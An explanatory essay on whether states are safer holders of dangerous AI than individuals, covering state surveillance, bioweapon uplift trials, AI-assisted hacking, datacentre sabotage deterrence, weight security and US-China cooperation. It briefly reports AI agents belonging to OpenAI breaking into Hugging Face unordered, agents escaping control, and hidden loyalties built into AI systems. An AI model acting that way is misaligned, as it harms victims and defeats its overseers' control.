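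They start from the premise that even dictators rely on others to fight and to run the government. They identify three ways AI could change this. A leader could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into a system that appears to serve everyone, so that an army might adopt it without knowing whom it would obey in a crisis. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and plan a coup with abilities nobody else has.

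Forethought names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies among the people most likely to try to use AI to seize power. So a capability first held by an accountable government, or by a company subject to its laws, could end up with a faction that is accountable to nobody. Other countries could still threaten to retaliate if that faction attacked them, but its own citizens might have lost the means to remove it.

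This forecast concerns systems that no government is known to have put in charge of its army. Armed robots would also need fuel, repairs and ammunition, and the people who supply them could refuse to work. But a ruler would need only enough machines to carry out the orders his soldiers would refuse.

### What governments have deployed

Governments often exaggerate what their surveillance can do. *Global AI Ethics* (2019) describes Chinese police glasses that were supposed to pick out criminals but worked only if the person being scanned stood still for several seconds, and billboards that displayed jaywalkers' faces after people had sorted through the photographs by hand. Exaggerated claims can still deter people who believe them from protesting, but they are poor evidence of what AI adds to a state's power.

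The evidence of actual use is much stronger in Xinjiang. Police there used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits. When Human Rights Watch examined the police app in 2019, it found instructions to investigate people for reasons such as using an unusual amount of electricity. Leaked government documents published that year by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists show that the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week in June 2017. Officials sent 15,683 of them to what the documents call education and training, and criminally detained 706. In 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China's detentions in Xinjiang might amount to crimes against humanity. Many of the platform's rules were simple enough to need no AI, so even crude software can help a state imprison people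 on a large scale if its police act on the results.

In October 2025, OpenAI reported that a user apparently linked to the Chinese government had asked ChatGPT to help draft a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records and flag travel by Uyghurs. OpenAI did not show that anyone had built the system.

Iran has used both AI and simpler tools to enforce its rules on women's dress. In March 2025 a UN fact-finding mission reported that the authorities had installed facial recognition at the entrance to Amirkabir University in Tehran and used drones to look for women without headscarves. It also described Nazer, an app that police and approved volunteers use to report the number plate of a car carrying an unveiled woman. The car's owner then gets a text message warning that the police may impound the vehicle. The app automates the penalty but relies on a person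 to spot the offence. In 2022 Iranian officials had announced that they would use facial recognition to identify unveiled women on public transport, though the announcement alone doesn't show how widely they did so.

North Korea seems to depend least on AI. In September 2025 the UN human rights office, drawing on interviews with more than 300 people who had left the country, reported that surveillance had become more pervasive over the previous decade, partly because of new technology. The best-known examples are phones that block unapproved files and take regular screenshots for inspectors. North Korean researchers have worked on facial recognition, but there is little public evidence of how the police use it. The state already watches its people closely without AI, through neighbourhood units whose leaders report on each household.

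### Exiles

Some governments attack people who have fled abroad, even though an attack also violates the host country's sovereignty, which should make exiles safer. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, counted more than 1,200 physical attacks, abductions and forced returns of exiles by 48 governments between 2014 and 2024. China was responsible for the most.

The host country's response depends on how alarming the attack is. In 2018 Russian operatives used a nerve agent to poison Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain, in the English city of Salisbury. Britain and its allies expelled about 150 Russian diplomats. Host countries rarely respond as strongly when a state monitors an exile's social media accounts or sends police to her mother's home.

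AI makes it cheaper for a state to monitor its critics abroad. In February 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts whose users were working on a tool to search social media for calls for anti-China protests in Western countries. The users claimed that the tool's reports went to Chinese embassies and intelligence officers, but OpenAI could not confirm this. If the claim was true, the tool was already in use. A host government could expel the diplomats who received the reports, but it could do little to protect a protester's relatives in China.

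### Safer for whom

The claim that states are safer recipients than terrorists concerns attacks on other countries, so it holds at most for people outside the recipient state's borders. The United States may be able to deter China from attacking Los Angeles, but that does not protect a Uyghur in Kashgar from the Chinese government. A ranking that counts only foreign victims leaves out everyone a state could harm at home, and China alone has about 1.4 billion people.

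Terrorists also attack people who live under dictatorships. Islamic State bombers killed more than 90 people in the Iranian city of Kerman in January 2024, and a pandemic started by terrorists would not spare these populations. Iranians therefore have a good reason to want dangerous AI kept from terrorists, but this does not show that they would be safe if their own government had it.

Another reply is that governments repressed their people long before AI. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 employees and even more informants in a country of 16 million people. Only the repression that AI adds therefore counts against giving it to a state, and *AI-tocracy* is one of the few attempts to measure any of it. AI may add the least in a state that already watches everyone, as North Korea tries to, and the most where a government wanted to but could not afford the staff.

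A defender of the claim can also say, correctly, that denying AI to repressive governments is a separate policy. Someone can think that terrorists are worse recipients than Iran and still want export controls on surveillance technology for Iran. But anyone who uses the ranking to argue that selling a system to a hostile government is acceptable also has to consider how that government would use it at home. A system that finds faces in a crowd may seem harmless by the standard of deterrence because it adds almost nothing to the government's ability to attack other countries, yet add a great deal to its power over its own citizens.

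## Individuals with the destructive power of states

AI that lets a ruler manage with fewer soldiers and officials may also let a private person carry out an attack that used to take an organisation. A superempowered individual is a person or very small group that can use technology to do harm once possible only for states. To deter such people by punishment, a government has to be able to find them, and there could be a great many.

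### The history of the idea

The New York Times columnist Thomas Friedman popularised the phrase "super-empowered individuals" in his book on globalisation, *The Lexus and the Olive Tree* (1999). He argued that cheap communications, travel and finance let some people influence world affairs without a government's backing. His examples included Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her campaign against landmines, and Osama bin Laden. Friedman saw the 1998 US cruise missile strikes on bin Laden's Afghan camps as a superpower fighting a "super-empowered angry man". But bin Laden still depended on an organisation with money, training camps and many followers.

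In his essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" (2000), Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, pointed out that nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities. He feared that individuals could misuse genetics, nanotechnology and robotics without either.

Benjamin Wittes and Gabriella Blum applied the idea to security policy in *The Future of Violence* (2015). They describe a world in which anyone may be able to attack anyone else from anywhere, so people have to fear a huge number of strangers as well as a few hostile governments. One of their examples is Luis Mijangos, a Californian hacker who took over more than 100 computers and blackmailed women and girls with what he found. Wittes and Blum add that the same technologies spread the means of defence, and that governments will depend more on the private companies whose networks and services attackers use.

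In "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are beneficial or mixed, but a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from ordinary materials. Bostrom thinks such a world would almost certainly be ruined unless governments could reliably stop people before they acted, because a few people, whom he calls the "apocalyptic residual", would use the bomb even if doing so greatly harmed them.

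Threats of punishment can't deter what Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves. He therefore considers stronger global governance and preventive policing, including, in the extreme case, constant surveillance of everyone. Such surveillance would give governments even more power over their own people than China has used in Xinjiang. Bostrom doesn't claim that anyone has yet invented a "black ball", his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

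### Why skill and malice seldom meet

Trained biologists have worked with deadly viruses for decades, yet none is known to have started a pandemic on purpose. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei says he thinks this is because the ability and motive needed to kill on that scale seldom occur in the same person. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate, a disciplined personality and a promising career to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers can attack a school, but he lacks the training and patience to make a biological weapon. Amodei fears that AI will give the loner a virologist's skill.

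Suppose 10,000 people have the skill to kill on a huge scale, and one in a million of them wants to. The expected number of people with both the skill and the motive is 0.01, so there is probably nobody. If AI then gave the skill to 100 million ordinary people, of whom one in 100,000 wanted to kill on that scale, about 1,000 people would have both. The number of people with the skill would have grown 10,000-fold, but the number with both skill and motive would have grown 100,000-fold, because the newcomers are ten times as likely to have the motive.

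Some skilled people have become killers, and Amodei mentions the mathematician Theodore Kaczynski and the anthrax researcher Bruce Ivins. He also concedes that many known terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to contradict his argument. He answers that when an attack takes great skill, the people who succeed will be skilled even if skilled people seldom want to attack. The logic is sound, but it means the education of known attackers can't settle how often skilled people want to attack. Crimes that take little skill are better evidence, and Amodei points to school shootings.

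The objection Amodei takes most seriously is that people who could use AI to make a biological weapon may not choose to. The attacker might infect himself, he couldn't easily choose his victims, and the work could take months. A biological attack also offers none of the military fantasy that attracts many violent people. Amodei notes that mass murderers tend to copy one another, and that their preferred methods change even when technology doesn't. He would bet against an attack happening immediately once the means become widespread. But he considers the lack of interest "very flimsy protection", because motives can change and a single attack could kill millions.

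### What numbers do to the risk

Suppose N people or governments have the means to attack, and each attacks in a given year with probability p. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one attack is

1 − (1 − p)^N

because (1 − p)^N is the chance that all of them hold back.

| Who has the means | Yearly chance that each attacks | Chance of at least one attack in a year |
|---|---|---|
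| Nine states | 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |
| A million people | 1 in 1,000,000 | 63% |
| A million people | 1 in 2,000,000 | 39% |
| Ten million people | 1 in 1,000,000 | Over 99.9% |

Nine states have nuclear weapons. In the table, each state is a thousand times as likely to attack as each person, but the million people together pose a far greater risk. Deterrence lowers the probability that each actor attacks (p), while the spread of a capability raises the number of actors who have it (N). To bring the risk from a million people down to the 0.9% for the nine states, governments would have to reduce each person's p to about one in 111 million.

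The formula unrealistically treats everyone as equally likely to attack. If 999,900 of the million people would never attack and the other 100 each had a 1% chance of attacking in a given year, the average would still be one in a million and the risk of at least one attack that year would still be 63%. But threatening the public with punishment might do little or nothing, because most people were never going to attack and the other 100 may not fear punishment. Finding those 100 people would help more than threatening everyone else.

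The formula's assumption that actors behave independently is also doubtful. If attackers copy one another, attacks will cluster, so years with no attacks and years with several are both more likely than the formula suggests. Governments influence one another too, since one crisis can push several of them towards war.

The assumption that every attempt succeeds matters most. If only 1% of attempts by the million people succeed, the chance of at least one successful attack falls from 63% to about 1%, roughly the same as for the nine states. The formula also ignores the size of the attack. If each individual's successful attack killed 10,000 people and each state's killed ten million, the expected yearly deaths at that success rate would be about 100 from the individuals and 90,000 from the states. A pathogen could reverse that ranking, because a contagious disease can spread far beyond where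 a small group released it.

"Who Should We Fear More" (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models a biological attack as a chain of steps that must all succeed. When the chain is long, the attacker is most likely to be a powerful one, even though weak ones are far more numerous. As the chain gets shorter, weak attackers can become the more likely source. For example, if a state has a 90% chance of completing each step and a small group has a 30% chance, a ten-step attack succeeds 35% of the time for the state and about six times in a million for the group. If seven of the steps are removed, the chances rise to 73% and 2.7%. AI that can do whole steps for an attacker would therefore increase the group's chance of success by a much larger factor than the state's.

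### What Aum Shinrikyo could not do

A group that intends mass killing can fail to achieve it, as Aum Shinrikyo did with biological weapons. The cult, which carried out the Tokyo subway attack, had many scientists and engineers. Seiichi Endo, who led its biological work, had studied virology at Kyoto University. According to Amodei, the cult tried to produce both anthrax and Ebola. In 1993 its members sprayed anthrax from the roof of a building in Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. The cult was more effective with chemical weapons, killing people with sarin in 1994 and 1995.

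Amodei thinks Endo lacked the expertise and resources to succeed, and that AI could now supply some of what he lacked. But the cult's failures also had other causes. Richard Danzig and colleagues interviewed former members for a 2011 study and described accidents and repeated setbacks. An AI system might have corrected Endo's scientific mistakes but could not have made the cult's members careful or patient.

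### AI and novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) provides the best evidence on whether AI could help an amateur with such work. It reports a trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading AI models of mid-2025, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The participants worked without training for eight weeks in a real laboratory, on harmless tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

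The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily produce. The AI users had more success in growing cells, though the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people completed the step with AI than without it. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

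Specialists and expert forecasters had predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without. The result surprised most of them, and several lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat, one of the trial's researchers wrote for METR (2026).

So few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. The trial is much stronger evidence against a very large effect. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested models were "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The trial's estimate fits a doubling but not really a tripling, at least for novices doing lab work.

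AI helps much more with work that people can do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on sets of difficult questions and programming problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

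The novices also left much of the models' capabilities unused. On a test of troubleshooting virology lab work, experts scored 22% and novices with AI scored 28%, while recent models alone scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. A person who learned to use the models well, or just followed good advice, could have gained more from them.

Scientists disagree about why AI didn't help more in the laboratory. Many point to the need for tacit knowledge, skill that people acquire by practice and can't easily put into words. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube their most helpful resource, perhaps because they could watch someone do the work. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist quoted by Hindustan Times, also stresses how hard it is to move from theory to practice.

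In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) blame part of the failure on bad advice from the models. They reread the participants' conversations and notebooks for one of the core tasks and found that only 29 of the people with AI had a plan that could have worked. The original analysis had recorded 56 as having chosen the right materials, and because only 12 of those finished, hands-on work looked like the obstacle. As many as 12 of the 29 with a workable plan (41%) may have managed the physical work. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the others, so a new trial could find a larger effect.

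Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, go further, arguing that inexperience is a weak safeguard because the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills. They and Rodriguez work at SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that campaigns against biological threats. The notebooks partly support their argument, but 12 successes in one task don't show that anyone could complete a whole project. Only nine of the 153 participants finished even the core sequence.

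In the trial, the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. But he could study at home, take longer than eight weeks and use better models, and he might already know some biology. The researcher who wrote for METR expects it to be much harder to test whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons, yet such a team might need much less help to become dangerous.

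Newer studies have not replaced the trial. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares uplift studies dating back to 2023, several of which had only 8 to 30 participants. Most of the early studies found no significant effect. A later test of Claude Opus 4 found a 2.53-fold improvement, but this kind of test usually measures written plans. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work.

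In November 2026 the AI company Reflection published another small test, which compared how much its new model, Beam, and an existing Chinese model, Kimi K3, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the study as not statistically significant, and nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. The comparison also doesn't show how much either model helps, since both might help a great deal and still score the same. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. Until such results appear, the best laboratory evidence concerns models more than a year old.

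### Lone hackers with AI

Individual hackers already use AI to do the work of a team. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a single criminal had used its programming tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including health care providers and emergency services. He then demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. In February 2026 Amazon described a Russian-speaking attacker, either one person or a small group, who had used commercial AI to break into more than 600 firewalls in over 55 countries in about five weeks.

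Amazon judged that the attacker had limited skills. He got in through weak passwords and moved on when he met better defences. AI let him attack far more targets than he could have alone, without making him good at attacking difficult ones.

Tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that this limit is weakening. In December 2025 AISI reported that AI models could complete about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. In an April 2026 AISI test, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed an entire 20-hour simulated attack on a company network in three of ten attempts. But the simulation had no defenders to notice and respond to the intruder, and few people outside Anthropic could use the model at the time.

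These operators have caused damage that once required a criminal gang, but much less than a state can cause. None is publicly known to have used AI to shut down a national power grid or cause mass deaths. Amodei worries more about biological attacks than cyberattacks, partly because cyberattacks are much less likely to kill people and partly because defenders have a better chance of keeping up with them.

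### The case for expecting less

CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, by the terrorism scholar Daniel Byman and the computer scientist V. S. Subrahmanian, predicts that AI will make existing kinds of terrorism somewhat more effective rather than create new ones. Terrorists seldom invent weapons because failed experiments waste money and can expose the group, while guns and bombs are reliable. Guns and bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade. Many attackers fail because they panic or make simple mistakes, which better information doesn't prevent.

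The paper predicts that help from AI will make low-level attackers modestly more competent. It cites an Indian indictment that reportedly accuses the main suspect in a 2025 bombing in Delhi of consulting YouTube and ChatGPT about weapons. In its view, most terrorist groups have little interest in a pandemic, because it would kill their own supporters.

That reasoning applies best to organisations with supporters to protect. Byman and Subrahmanian accept that it applies poorly to cults and to "nihilistic violent extremists", the FBI's term for people who hate society and want it to collapse. Many of these extremists want mass casualties and have no supporters who could restrain them. The CSIS brief and Amodei therefore broadly agree about who is most worrying. They disagree mostly about how soon AI will make those people competent, and on this the laboratory trial supports the CSIS view for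 the models of 2025.

In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Fishman (2026) argues that focusing on catastrophe distracts from a nearer danger. He expects small groups to use drones with simple AI models to attack specific people from a distance, probably within a few years. A terrorist who doesn't mind hitting the wrong person can use a cheaper, less accurate system than an army would accept. Fishman used to run Facebook's work against terrorist groups and now sells safety services to AI companies, a commercial interest he acknowledges.

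Brookings' *Democratizing harm* observes that AI-equipped drones were until recently available only to wealthy states and the groups they sponsored. Such a drone can let its owner kill a well-guarded person, such as a minister, from far away. Only states used to have that ability, although it does not amount to the destructive power of a state.

### When "state" and "non-state" stop helping

As individuals acquire abilities that only states used to have, some states behave more like private criminals. North Korea robs cryptocurrency exchanges for revenue, and Chinese ministries have bought stolen emails from a hacking company. Governments also buy abilities they could not develop themselves. For example, the Israeli company NSO Group has sold them Pegasus, a program that secretly takes over mobile phones.

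Private companies make decisions that governments used to make. Few states could build a model like Mythos, and Anthropic chose which organisations would get it first. In 2022 Elon Musk affected the war in Ukraine by refusing to extend his Starlink satellite service for a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet off Crimea.

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face do not fit well as either deterrable states or undeterrable non-state actors. They belonged to OpenAI, a non-state actor, but nobody at the company had ordered the attack.

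Four features are better indicators of how dangerous a recipient is than its legal status. The first is whether the person who makes the decision has something to lose that others can reach. The second is whether the recipient's actions can be traced to it. The third is self-control, which is the recipient's ability to keep its own staff, software and weapons from acting without permission or ending up with someone else. The fourth is the number of recipients.

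| Recipient | Something to lose | Traceability | Self-control | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great power | A great deal | High for open attacks, lower for secret ones | Usually good, but secrets leak | Very few |
| Small hostile state | Its ruler's life and power | Similar, with fewer places to hide | Depends on its hackers and officials | Few |
| Leading AI company | Revenue, reputation, executives' freedom | Good if it checks and shares its records | Imperfect, since agents have escaped | Few |
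| Hired hackers | Income and freedom | Varies with their skill | Often poor | Many |
| Lone attacker with an open-weight model | Perhaps nothing he values | Low if he works privately | Unpredictable | Potentially very many |
| AI agents outside anyone's control | Nothing known | Depends on their owner's records | None that people can rely on | Could grow by copying |

By these measures, a well-run company may be a safer recipient than a small hostile state. A state with cities, leaders and wealth at risk can still be dangerous if it can't control its own hackers. Amodei is probably right that "even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks", but this offers little protection if an official sells the model.

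Unlike the other features, the number of recipients is not a property of any single recipient. A company that sells a model to one more customer, or a government that approves one more recipient, may correctly judge that this adds almost nothing to the risk. But after a million such decisions, if each recipient independently has a one-in-a-million chance of carrying out an attack in a given year, the chance of at least one attack that year is 63%.

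## How policy treats the two kinds of recipient

A government can threaten each of a few rival powers, but it can't threaten a million unknown individuals one by one. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and colleagues, therefore proposes deterring great powers and denying rogue actors access to dangerous AI capabilities. "Rogue actors" is a term it uses for both terrorist groups and small pariah states such as North Korea.

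### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the paper's form of deterrence for great powers, would deter them from building a dominant AI system, not from attacking with one. The paper's main concern is AI that does AI research without human help. Even if this made research only ten times faster, a decade of progress would take a year. The first country to build such AI might develop weapons that defeat its rivals' nuclear forces, or it might lose control of the AI. Either outcome would endanger its rivals, so the paper predicts that they would sabotage the project before it succeeds.

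A rival would start by spying on the developer. Next it could secretly spoil training runs or steal the model's weights. It could then openly hack a datacentre's cooling or power supply and, in the extreme case, bomb the site. A developer could bury its datacentre, but construction would take three to five times as long and the project could cost several hundred billion dollars. To keep sabotage from leading to war, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make clear what they would attack, build large datacentres far from cities and let rivals inspect them.

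*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) answers several critics, some of whom objected that a victim might not know who sabotaged its project. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this doesn't matter, because the sabotage is pre-emptive and not a response to an attack. A government holds back because it expects its project to fail, no matter who sabotages it.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a harder objection. A government that gives up its project loses it just as surely as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well try. If success is worth 100 and the project costs 10, trying is worthwhile on average unless the chance of sabotage is above 90%. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that even a determined government would have to spend money on protection instead of research. They add that it might choose safer methods if rivals threatened only the most dangerous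 ones, but both points support expecting delay more than restraint.

Rivals may also not know when to act. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that the decisive stage of automated research could last only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja think most projections have it lasting months or years. They add that a threat can work without a precise limit. Their example is that no rival has shut down the American power grid with a cyberattack, even though the United States has never said exactly how it would respond. But rivals may have had other reasons not to attack the grid.

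Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and gives each a probability. ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at everything of strategic importance.)

| Claim | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence | 70% |
| If so, China sabotages American AI enough to delay it by at least six months | 60% |
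| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that the threat or use of sabotage slows AI development by six months or more. The figures are personal judgements, but they show how many conditions must hold for that to happen. China might hold back, for example, because it fears American retaliation or expects to catch up by copying American models. Delaney notes that Russia may have more reason than China to attack, because it can't compete in AI by other means. If so, a state that is easy to deter in other matters isn't necessarily cautious in this standoff.

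### Tracking chips and screening users

For rogue actors, Hendrycks and colleagues propose three means of denial: tracking chips, securing model weights and screening how people use AI services.

A government would track chips by requiring sellers to get a licence that names each buyer and to report any resale. Inspectors would use tamper-evident cameras to help check that the chips were still where the buyer had declared them. The chips could also report their own location. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a chip that responds to a server within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of it. A chip could shut itself down if it crossed a forbidden border or failed to renew its electronic licence.

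American export controls already treat hostile states differently from one another. The United States bans almost all exports to North Korea and Iran, while its rules for China depend on the chip and the buyer. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, which is not its most advanced chip, if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The controls on China are mainly meant to slow a rival, so they are weak evidence of how Washington would treat a state it worried about only as a possible source of leaks. Export controls also don't stop anyone from running a small published model on an ordinary graphics card.

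Screening applies to people who use a model through its developer. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and check customers' identities. Hendrycks and colleagues would let a virologist with a legitimate need use functions that a new, anonymous account could not. They report that some systems withstood tens of thousands of attempts to get around their safeguards before one succeeded. They would also make developers partly liable if someone used their models to cause great harm. That liability is a form of punishment, and it applies to companies that courts can reach.

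### How secure model weights need to be

Much of the discussion about protecting weights uses five security levels from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report that drew on interviews with 32 experts. Each level describes the attackers a developer should be able to stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime gangs and insiders |
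| 4 | The most capable states in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states when the model is a top priority |

Someone who steals a trained model avoids the cost of training it, which is most of the model's cost. RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, compared with less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (about 750 words). It also mentions two powerful models, from Meta and the French company Mistral, that had already leaked. Neither leak seems to have required a state's skills. Meta's model appeared online after the company shared it with researchers, and Mistral blamed a customer's employee for its leak.

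Hendrycks argues that reaching level 3 or 4 matters more than reaching level 5. He considers protection against a superpower implausible because it could take years of extreme effort and drive away much of the workforce. More than a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals, and many others would struggle to get a security clearance. Moving the remaining staff to an isolated site might also convince China that the United States was trying to dominate it.

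Anyone who wants mutual sabotage to work has a further reason to stop short of level 5. Delaney points out that they might leave projects somewhat exposed so that rivals can see what is happening and use cyberattacks instead of bombs. But a rival that can get in to spoil a training run may also be able to copy the weights.

The main objection to stopping at level 3 or 4 is that a state that steals weights may then lose them, as the NSA lost its hacking tools. Suppose criminals have a 5% chance of stealing a model in a given year, while a rival state has a 50% chance, and there is a 4% chance that the state's copy then reaches terrorists. Theft by the state adds a risk of only 2%, so stopping the criminals matters more. But if the state guards its copy badly and the chance of a further leak is 40%, the added risk is 20%. The case for stopping at level 3 or 4 therefore depends on how well the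 state guards its copy, which the original owner can't control.

In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led the RAND study, calls for a national effort to reach the highest level. Nevo warns that AI will increasingly help less-resourced attackers too. If AI gives criminal gangs some of the skills of an intelligence agency, security that stops them today may later fail. In May 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first version of a technical standard for level 5. Thiergart's task force hopes leading developers will have such protection by 2028, partly to keep unsafe models from "malicious state and non-state actors", according to Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*.

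Even perfect protection of a model's weights would not protect the methods used to train it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* identifies 44 ways to steal such knowledge and notes that some of it can leak in a short conversation. A rival with many chips could use it to build a similar model, while a terrorist group with few chips could do much less with it. This kind of theft therefore mostly benefits states.

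### Who gets the strongest models

AI companies now restrict their best hacking tools. In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach "Critical" for cyber capabilities, the highest risk level in its safety framework. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities, although OpenAI planned to widen access later. Anthropic had also limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April.

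Access under these restrictions depended on whether the developer knew the customer and believed that it would use the model for defence, not on whether the customer was a state. A software company that Anthropic trusted could use Mythos to repair its products, while most of the world's governments could not.

The US government also takes part in such choices, but has not made clear how it decides. Executive Order 14409 provides for classified tests of AI models and for "trusted partners", but that status has no established criteria, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. A Lawfare article argues that an arbitrary review with unknown standards is unlikely to make AI reliably safer, and may reward good relations with officials as much as good safeguards. It adds that checks before release miss dangers inside AI companies.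 The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, so screening its customers would not have stopped them.

### Cooperation between the United States and China

The United States and China have a strong reason to cooperate in keeping dangerous AI capabilities from terrorists. If American models refuse to help with a biological weapon but Chinese models don't, a terrorist will use a Chinese one. In the Brookings essays, Chan calls this "safety arbitrage" and proposes that the two countries agree on shared limits for cyber, chemical and biological requests. He also wants them to exchange information about people who have tried to misuse AI, and to set up a hotline in case a group makes its attack look like the other country's.

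Hendrycks and colleagues cite the precedent of the United States helping Russia secure its nuclear and chemical weapons materials after the Soviet Union collapsed. Neither country wanted terrorists to get them. AI is harder for countries to police jointly. Brookings contributor Michael O'Hanlon notes that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make nuclear programmes easier to monitor.

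Official progress has been slow. The US and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, without substantive results. That November they agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, the US government announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on 25 September 2026, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, with the next exchange due by November.

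If American officials had suspected China of the attack on Hugging Face in July, Beijing could have used an incident channel to deny it at once and perhaps offer evidence. But a guilty government would deny it too, so the channel helps only if each side can check some of what the other tells it.

Zheng Lefeng, a Chinese contributor to the Brookings essays, doubts that agreements between the United States and China would be enough, because groups could turn to models and services in whichever country regulates them least. Zheng would begin with such agreements and extend them through the United Nations. That system would still hold governments responsible, and many lack the staff and technical knowledge to supervise AI developers.

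### Using the delay to build defences

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), accepts that AI could help terrorists cause a catastrophe but doubts that anyone can keep such AI from them for long. She argues that the best models keep getting more expensive to build, so governments can watch the few companies able to afford them, but the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. If a dangerous model costs $100 million to train and the price falls by two-thirds each year, an equivalent costs about $1.2 million after four years. Terrorists need only a model that is good enough, so controls would have to cover ever more people and become more intrusive while working less well.

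Toner would treat the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability as an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use that time to screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment, prepare to make vaccines quickly and help power companies improve their security. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had similarly urged governments to reduce the harm a capability does once it has spread, as well as trying to limit its spread.

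Toner and Hendrycks disagree less than her title suggests. She supports targeted delays, such as keeping new models private for a while. She says that Hendrycks and colleagues want to stop the spread indefinitely, but their paper describes nonproliferation as a way to give governments time to make society more resilient, "not a permanent solution." They differ more over emphasis. If nonproliferation mainly delays the spread, a government that spends heavily on tracking chips and little on vaccines wastes much of the time it gains.

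Toner's approach depends on starting early. Open-weight models are only months behind the leading models at hacking, so a government that waits until a capability appears will have little time for anything slower than a software update. In 2025, Toner thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens. The later laboratory trial, in which AI made little difference to novices, suggests there may have been more time than she feared. She concedes that adaptation might not be fast enough if several new threats arrived within a few years.

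### A declared policy on attacks against AI developers

For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and other organisations what would do most for AI security. A national deterrence strategy ranked first in importance. Under this strategy, the United States would decide in advance how to respond, for instance with sanctions, if another state stole model weights or sabotaged AI infrastructure. A detailed, mostly secret policy would guide officials, and a shorter public statement would warn adversaries without committing the country to an exact response.

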